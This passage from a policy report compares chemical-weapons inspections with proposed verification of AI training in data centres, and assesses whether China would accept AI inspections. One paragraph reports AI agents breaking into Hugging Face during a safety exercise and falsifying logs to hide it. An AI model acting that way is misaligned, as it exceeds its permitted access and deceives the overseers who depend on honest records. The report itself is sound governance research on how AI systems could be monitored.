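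Inspectors could later pick some hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would rerun the declared work and compare the results. The operator could not rewrite the record, because altered data would produce a different hash. If one record in 1,000 were false, inspectors would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record in 3,200 random checks. Such a system could provide far more samples than OPCW inspectors collect.

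The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out of the data centre over the cables. It would not prevent the training itself, and someone would still have to stop staff from physically carrying the model out. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, but they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Training also leaves records. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes "training transcripts", which include copies of the model's weights that the developer saves during training. Inspectors could start from one copy, repeat a short stretch of the training, and check that the result matches the next copy.

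Inspectors could then do something like a chemical mass balance, with chip-hours in place of tonnes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an operator should show that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the records account for 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 could still supply about 5×10^23 operations. A 5% gap would be enough to exceed the limit that Scher and colleagues propose in two months.

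These records are useful to inspectors only if neither the operator nor its AI systems can alter them. VOA, citing Reuters, says that nearly 700 AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

### Testing the model

An agreement might also require tests before a developer releases a model widely. Baker and colleagues give the example of testing how much a model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the developer used, which they could do by comparing hashes of the weights. They would also have to decide what the test results mean.

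A chemical inspector can usually check whether a particular substance is present. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say an AI inspector would have to decide whether a capability is dangerous, which takes more judgement. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate research problem, because a model could pass the agreed test and still be dangerous.

Hiring people to make these judgements would be expensive. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million. The tests would also need frequent revision, because AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months.

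### Why an AI inspection could give away the product

A chemical inspector who learns a company's recipe still needs a plant, raw materials and skilled staff to use it. A model's weights, by contrast, are numbers in a file that can be copied. A file of a trillion weights at two bytes each is two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Over a 100-gigabit link, which Cankaya and colleagues say is typical for a data centre's outside connection, it could leave the building in under three minutes.

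A copy of a model's weights works exactly like the original. Whoever has it can skip the training and needs only enough chips to run the model, usually far fewer than training requires. The company may not notice the theft because it still has the original. An inspector who got hold of the weights would have the company's main product, not just information about how to make it.

Copying also makes disarmament harder to verify. OPCW inspectors can count shells as they go into a furnace. If a government agreed to delete a forbidden model, inspectors could watch officials erase every drive in a data centre and still not know whether a copy existed elsewhere.

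Managed access would help less in AI than in a chemical plant, because the weights, code and data are often both what inspectors need to check and what the company most needs to protect.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes, as one technical answer, a data centre that both sides have checked and that can run computations without exposing private data. A developer could load its encrypted model there, and the computers would run the agreed tests and release only the results.

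Both sides would need to trust the computers, which is difficult when either might have tampered with the chips during design or manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method of checking chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their device avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust. It splits the light in the optical cable that carries the hashes, so the operator can see everything the inspectors receive.

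Another answer is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a company could prove that the model with a particular hash scored below a danger limit while keeping the weights secret. But these proofs usually reveal the model's basic design, and they are hard to use on the largest models because producing one takes far more computing than running the model.

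Developers could also put a secure processor beside each chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says one version could probably be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips. Ansari is less optimistic about counters built into the chips themselves. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough chips have them. Of the 20 hardware methods he assessed, the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

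The engineering company Amodo, which hosted the H200s for both Kimpson's and Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments, says it is building a pilot system that reruns declared work on a rack of these chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a test site run by another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. This account comes from the developers themselves and gives no results yet.

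### How quickly a violation could do harm

The table compares a chemical inspection with the main proposals for AI.

| | Chemical plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| What the government declares | Sites, chemicals and yearly amounts | Chips, their locations and large training runs |
| Threshold | Kilograms or tonnes a year | Operations in a training run, or chips in one place |
| Sample | Material from a pipe or tank | A power recording, data that matches a hash, or a repeated stretch of training |
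| Bookkeeping | Mass balance | Chip-hours |
| Main secret | The recipe and the customers | The model itself |
| What must follow a violation before it does harm | Making the agent, filling weapons and delivering them | Finishing the training, then copying or running the model |

Inspectors would have the best chance of preventing harm before training ends. A large training run may take months, so an alarm in the first week would leave plenty of time to stop it. Once the run is finished, the operator could send copies of the model abroad within minutes.

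This makes challenge inspections harder to adapt to AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) borrows them from the Chemical Weapons Convention for sites that governments suspect of breaking a computing limit. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) says that the OPCW's authority to carry them out has been crucial to the treaty's effectiveness. But no member has requested one, so any effect must have come from deterrence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that inspections don't depend on one government being willing to accuse another.

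Even an automatic inspection would have to begin quickly. The chemical treaty allows a delay of five days, which would matter little at the start of a 100-day training run but would be more than enough time after the run to copy the model and erase the original. Chemical inspectors may watch the exits, but that would not help much with AI, because they are not allowed to search people and a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

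## Would China accept AI inspections for the reasons it accepted chemical ones?

China probably would not accept AI inspections for the same reasons. It let in chemical inspectors when they threatened few of its important secrets, but AI inspectors would start with some of its most valuable ones. It might still accept limited checks at declared civilian data centres, particularly if it got better access to chips in return. But the United States is now at least as large an obstacle, because President Trump opposes global regulation of AI.

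The table compares the conditions that helped China accept chemical inspection with the situation in AI at the end of November 2026.

| Condition | Chemical weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low military value | China relied on nuclear weapons instead | Does not hold |
| Trade penalty for outsiders | Members stopped Schedule 2 trade with non-members | Could hold, but US chip controls apply whatever China signs |
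| A grievance the treaty would serve | Japan's abandoned weapons | Nothing as specific |
| Equal rules | The same ban and inspections for everyone | Possible on paper, but a limit could preserve the American lead |
| Protected secrets | Managed access | Depends on unproven technology |
| US participation | Both countries ratified on the same day | Does not hold at present |
| Officials used to hosting inspectors | Grew mostly after China joined | Holds in part |

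### What China has agreed to so far

According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, China's November 2025 white paper on arms control has a full chapter on emerging fields, including AI and technology controls, which the 1995 and 2005 papers lacked. China therefore now treats AI as a subject for arms control. In the white paper's opening chapter, China's State Council Information Office complained that emerging fields lack international rules.

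China has also created its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's summary of the agreement does not mention inspectors or any duty to declare anything.

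In September 2026 China and the United States announced a dialogue on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". Both said they would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither committed to letting anyone check what it says.

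On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides, as the next step, to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to CNA's analysis of the summit, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The analysis mentions no separate session of the dialogue.

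Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Inspectors would find this promise very hard to check. They could watch an exercise in which an officer approves every strike, but the military could change the system's settings the next day so that strikes no longer needed approval.

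China has agreed to talk, to give warnings and to respect a principle, but none of these commitments includes on-site checks.

### A technology China wants to keep

China could give up chemical weapons because it had nuclear ones, but it has no such substitute for AI. China says in the white paper that fast-growing military uses of AI, outer space and cyberspace are changing the balance between attack and defence. AI is also important to China's civilian economy. The country's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

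If Beijing comes to see advanced AI as a strategic weapon, its nuclear policy will be a better guide than its chemical policy. China's State Council Information Office says each state should decide voluntarily how open to be about its nuclear forces, and that openness about intentions and policies is the most useful kind. But China wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make verifiable, legally binding cuts. Under an AI agreement on the same pattern, China would publish its policy and the United States would admit inspectors.

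China does support verification in some other treaties. It favours a binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism" for the Biological Weapons Convention, and an internationally verifiable ban on making fissile material for nuclear weapons. Neither the protocol nor the ban exists yet, so China has not had to accept inspections under them. Its support does show that it has no objection in principle to verification in sensitive fields, as long as the rules are multilateral and cover all the important countries.

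### Which secrets would each side protect?

Managed access lets a chemical company cover a machine during an inspection and still prove that its plant makes no nerve agent. AI inspections would need technical methods to protect secrets while proving compliance, such as power readings or hashes of data traffic. China would have to believe that the monitoring devices could not reveal more than the agreement allowed, and the United States would have to believe that China could not fake their results. Neither country is likely to trust a device built by the other alone.

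The two governments may also want to protect different secrets. For American companies, the greatest danger is that an inspector could copy a model's weights. China has promoted open-source AI, and Xi proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A developer that publishes its weights loses nothing if an inspector sees them, but it would still need to protect its unreleased models and training methods.

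China may consider the number and origin of its chips more sensitive than the weights of many of its models. This is a problem for inspection, because most proposals begin with a register of chips. It might also make a bargain possible, with strong protection for weights in return for strong protection for chip records.

### Why China would want to hide its chips

Members of the chemical treaty stopped selling Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside it, and any country could escape the ban by joining. The United States also restricts what China can buy, but nobody has offered to lift these controls if China accepts inspectors.

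Bessent says the most advanced chip China can buy is Nvidia's H200, and only under licence. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi, also restricts chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The rule's main test, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), is that a supplier needs a licence if it has reason to know that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing power.

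An H200 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold is about 760 chips, far below the roughly 10,000 that satellites can reliably spot. The rule also counts chips in linked data centres together, so a customer cannot avoid it by spreading its work across several sites.

Most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence as well. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

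The United States already collects some of the information an AI inspectorate would need, but for a different purpose. China has no say in how American officials use it and no right to inspect American data centres in return. China has the same objection to the Australia Group, whose members judge Chinese buyers in private.

These controls give China a strong reason not to declare its chips. Suppose China declared a million advanced chips, but American sales records accounted for only 700,000. Some of the other 300,000 might be Chinese-made, but American officials would ask how the rest had reached China and could use the answer to cut off suppliers. CNA has already reported a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

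An agreement could reduce this problem by forbidding governments to use declarations to enforce export controls. It could also require declarations to list existing chips but not where they came from. China would want these terms in writing, because the United States raised questions about its old chemical weapons programme for more than a decade after China declared it in 1997.

### Could access to chips bring China in?

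Chips could be a much stronger inducement than chemicals. The ban on Schedule 2 trade would probably have cost China less than $270 million a year, while advanced chips affect an industry worth hundreds of times as much. A treaty could copy the chemical rule by letting members buy advanced chips if they accept inspections.

The offer would have to include something China wants. Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200 while the country builds its own chip industry. He has an interest in playing down the effect of American controls, but if he is right, offering more H200s would do little to win China's cooperation. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would be a stronger incentive.

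Trump told Fox News that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. Selling them without conditions would give away an inducement the United States could have used to get inspections. But if it waited too long, Chinese chips might be good enough to make the offer worthless. Bessent thinks China is "many years behind", which would leave some time.

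China would also have to trust the United States to keep its promise to supply chips. The United States sanctioned Chinese chemical companies less than a month after the treaty took effect in 1997, and a later president could withdraw chip licences just as quickly. A phased exchange would be safer for both governments, with each round of inspections followed by an agreed number of chips.

China can also retaliate, which makes pressure less likely to work than it was in the 1990s. The United States extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, and China responded the next month with controls on rare earths. Both governments then suspended the measures. China has also threatened countermeasures against the November 2026 rule. If Washington presented restrictions on chip access as a punishment for refusing inspectors, China could withhold minerals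 instead of accepting inspections.

### No equivalent of Japan's weapons

China still values the legal claim on Japan that the chemical treaty gave it. In the 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office raised its count of documented Japanese chemical attacks from 1,241 in 2023 to 1,791. It also called for stronger OPCW "political review, supervision, and verification" of Japan's work.

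In AI, China's closest equivalent grievance is over chip export controls. In July 2026 Xi warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". A treaty might address this by limiting export controls among members. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention already made a similar promise, but it left each government to judge its own controls. China would probably demand a firmer rule, such as a panel that reviews refused sales. The United States would be reluctant to agree.

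Washington, meanwhile, has a grievance against China. Bessent says people are using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, and that an American lead is the best defence. Chinese officials could easily see a US request for inspections as an attempt to prove this accusation. Under the chemical treaty, China could at least point to inspections on its soil that it had itself requested.

### Equal rules for unequal countries

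A treaty could require both China and the United States to declare large data centres, admit the same number of inspectors and observe the same limit on training. But if the United States had better models and more chips when the limit began, these equal rules would help preserve its lead.

China would probably ask the country with the largest capacity to go first, as it did with chemical and nuclear weapons. It failed to get this in the chemical treaty, but it had no arsenal to protect and accepted equal rules anyway. It would have much more to lose by accepting equal rules for AI.

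China will also care about who runs the system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference in July that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO is a forum that China helped to design, but it is poorly suited to running inspections at present. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists Russia, Brazil and South Africa among WAICO's members, but not the United States, Japan, South Korea or any EU state. WAICO therefore could not inspect most American data centres, and it could not offer its members the best chips, because the countries that control the supply are not members.

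### Would the United States take part?

China is unlikely to open its data centres to inspectors if American ones stay closed. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But he also said AI had some bad elements and needed careful management, and he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety. He may therefore object mainly to international bodies, which would leave room for a deal between the two countries.

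A bilateral AI deal would be quite different from the chemical treaty. China has long preferred multilateral arms control to arrangements that the largest powers run between themselves, though here it would be one of those powers. A bilateral deal would be quicker to negotiate and would cover much of the most advanced AI work, but other countries could reasonably object that they had no part in writing it.

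American politics makes any promise less certain. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and a formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely, partly because Chinese officials see an internal fight in Washington and "don't really know who they can talk to".

### Officials with experience of inspectors

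China's experience of hosting chemical inspectors would transfer to AI more easily than any of its motives for accepting them. Staff at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology run chemical declarations and escort inspectors. In June 2025 one of the ministry's vice ministers, Zhang Yunming, opened a four-day workshop on AI and chemical safety that China organised with the OPCW in Shanghai. Participants came from 29 member states and the programme included site visits, according to CBW Magazine. The workshop was about using AI in chemistry and carrying out the chemical treaty, so it did not commit China to AI inspections.

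Chinese regulators also have some practice examining AI companies. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer it to the public to cooperate with official inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. Foreign inspectors would ask similar questions, but on behalf of governments that compete with China.

The nuclear test ban is a closer precedent. China has six certified monitoring stations for the treaty, including one in Kunming certified in August 2025. Such stations regularly send data to the treaty's organisation in Vienna, so China already hosts permanent international monitoring of the general kind that researchers recommend for AI. But the stations monitor for explosions anywhere in the world and do not record what happens inside a Chinese weapons laboratory, whereas a meter in a data centre would record what the centre's owner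 does there.

### The case against predicting from chemicals

Routine visits make up most of China's record of chemical inspections, and they take only about 370 inspector-days a year. An AI agreement that put one resident inspector in each of 20 Chinese data centres would take 7,300 inspector-days a year, about 20 times as many. The inspectors would also be working inside some of the country's most valuable sites.

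China has been less willing to accept more intrusive checks. It distrusted challenge inspections, though it has never had to host one, and it opposed findings of blame over chemical attacks in Syria. It would probably also oppose an AI inspectorate with the power to decide who was behind a cyberattack.

Some researchers want unusual computing activity to trigger an AI inspection automatically. Accusing governments would then no longer choose whom to inspect, a power China dislikes. But leaving the decision to governments has also protected China, because they have so far been too cautious to demand a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. With an automatic trigger, China could face far more inspections than its rivals would have risked requesting.

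A more basic problem is that the chemical treaty is a single case. China accepted it under different leaders, when the country was much weaker and recovering from the sanctions of 1989. Those circumstances could explain its decision better than the design of the inspections does, and designers of an AI treaty cannot recreate them.

### The case for some prediction

The record is more useful for predicting how China would behave after joining. China kept admitting chemical inspectors after American sanctions, during the trade disputes of the 2020s, and while it was losing votes over Syria. This suggests that it can keep routine inspections separate from its disputes with the United States, as long as the burden is predictable and Chinese officials manage the visits.

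The chemical talks also show that China can accept terms it dislikes, since it objected to the number of plants open to inspection but did not block the treaty. Early Chinese objections in AI negotiations would therefore be weak evidence that China would refuse in the end.

Fear of losing control of AI could make secrecy less valuable to China. A government normally hides a powerful weapon because it may want to use it. If Chinese leaders came to believe that nobody could control a certain kind of model, they would gain little by keeping the option to build it, and a lot by knowing that the United States was not building it either. To get inspections in the United States, they would have to accept them in China.

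Xi's remarks on human control fit this idea but are weak evidence for it. A leader can say that people should control AI while believing that his own engineers will keep it under control. Stronger evidence would be a step that slowed China's own AI development, such as delaying a leading Chinese model for safety reasons or stopping a training run.

### The agreement China might accept

Going by its record, China would be most likely to accept an agreement with these terms:

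- **Sites.** It would cover civilian data centres above a set size. Military sites would be outside it, or under much looser rules.
- **Declarations.** Governments would report computing power in broad ranges, as they do with quantities at Schedule 3 sites, and the inspectorate would keep the figures confidential.
- **Checks.** Devices that both sides had examined would record power use or hashed traffic. Inspectors would visit after giving notice, up to an annual limit for each country.
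- **Selection.** A published formula or a random draw would choose the sites, so that no government could pick them.
- **Findings.** Inspectors would report whether activity matched the declaration. Governments would decide what to do about a mismatch, and nobody would assign blame for attacks.
- **Benefits.** Members could buy an agreed class of chips, and could not use each other's declarations to impose sanctions.

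An annual limit on visits would weaken inspections less than it does under the chemical treaty, because there are fewer sites. If China declared 100 large data centres and accepted 20 visits a year, each would have a 20% chance of a visit, compared with 1.4% for a Chinese chemical plant under the same limit. The recording devices would cover the time between visits.

The agreement would still reveal little about undeclared sites, which is the main weakness of routine chemical inspection. A military exemption would also exclude work that each side may fear most. The United States might decide that such an agreement was not worth the risk to its companies' secrets. The agreement would be most useful if nearly all the chips needed for a dangerous training run were in large civilian data centres, and least useful once a few hundred hidden chips were enough.

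The two governments could start much smaller. If they exchange testing methods, each could then invite the other's experts to watch a test of a model that is already public. After that, each could try out a monitoring device at one civilian data centre. Either step would show more about China's attitude to inspection than another statement of principles would.

### What would change the odds?

| Event | Effect on the odds | Reason |
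|---|---|---|
| China lets foreign experts test a monitoring device in a data centre | Much higher | It would be the first real on-site access |
| The United States offers better chips in return for inspections | Higher | Joining would bring a trade benefit |
| Both governments report a serious loss of control and share the evidence | Higher | Each would gain from checking the other |
| WAICO requires its members to declare large data centres | Slightly higher | China would accept reporting, though without American participation |
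| The United States sells Blackwell chips without conditions, or China makes equally good ones | Lower | Chip access would lose its value as an inducement |
| Congress restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Lower | China would expect more pressure whatever it agreed to |
| Washington uses information from the dialogue to sanction a Chinese company | Much lower | Declaring chips would look dangerous |

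Several of these could happen soon. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. An analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such measures are probably "a pretty big red line" for China. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the Commerce Department is taking comments on its new chip rule until 18 January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations to become more confrontational once the new Congress meets.

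A few signs point the other way. China's account of the Shenzhen summit included a pledge to cooperate more on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that the United States, China and Russia also announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. If China agreed there to any new form of nuclear verification, that would be better evidence of whether it would accept AI inspections than its chemical record is, because it would be opening something it considers vital to outside checks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
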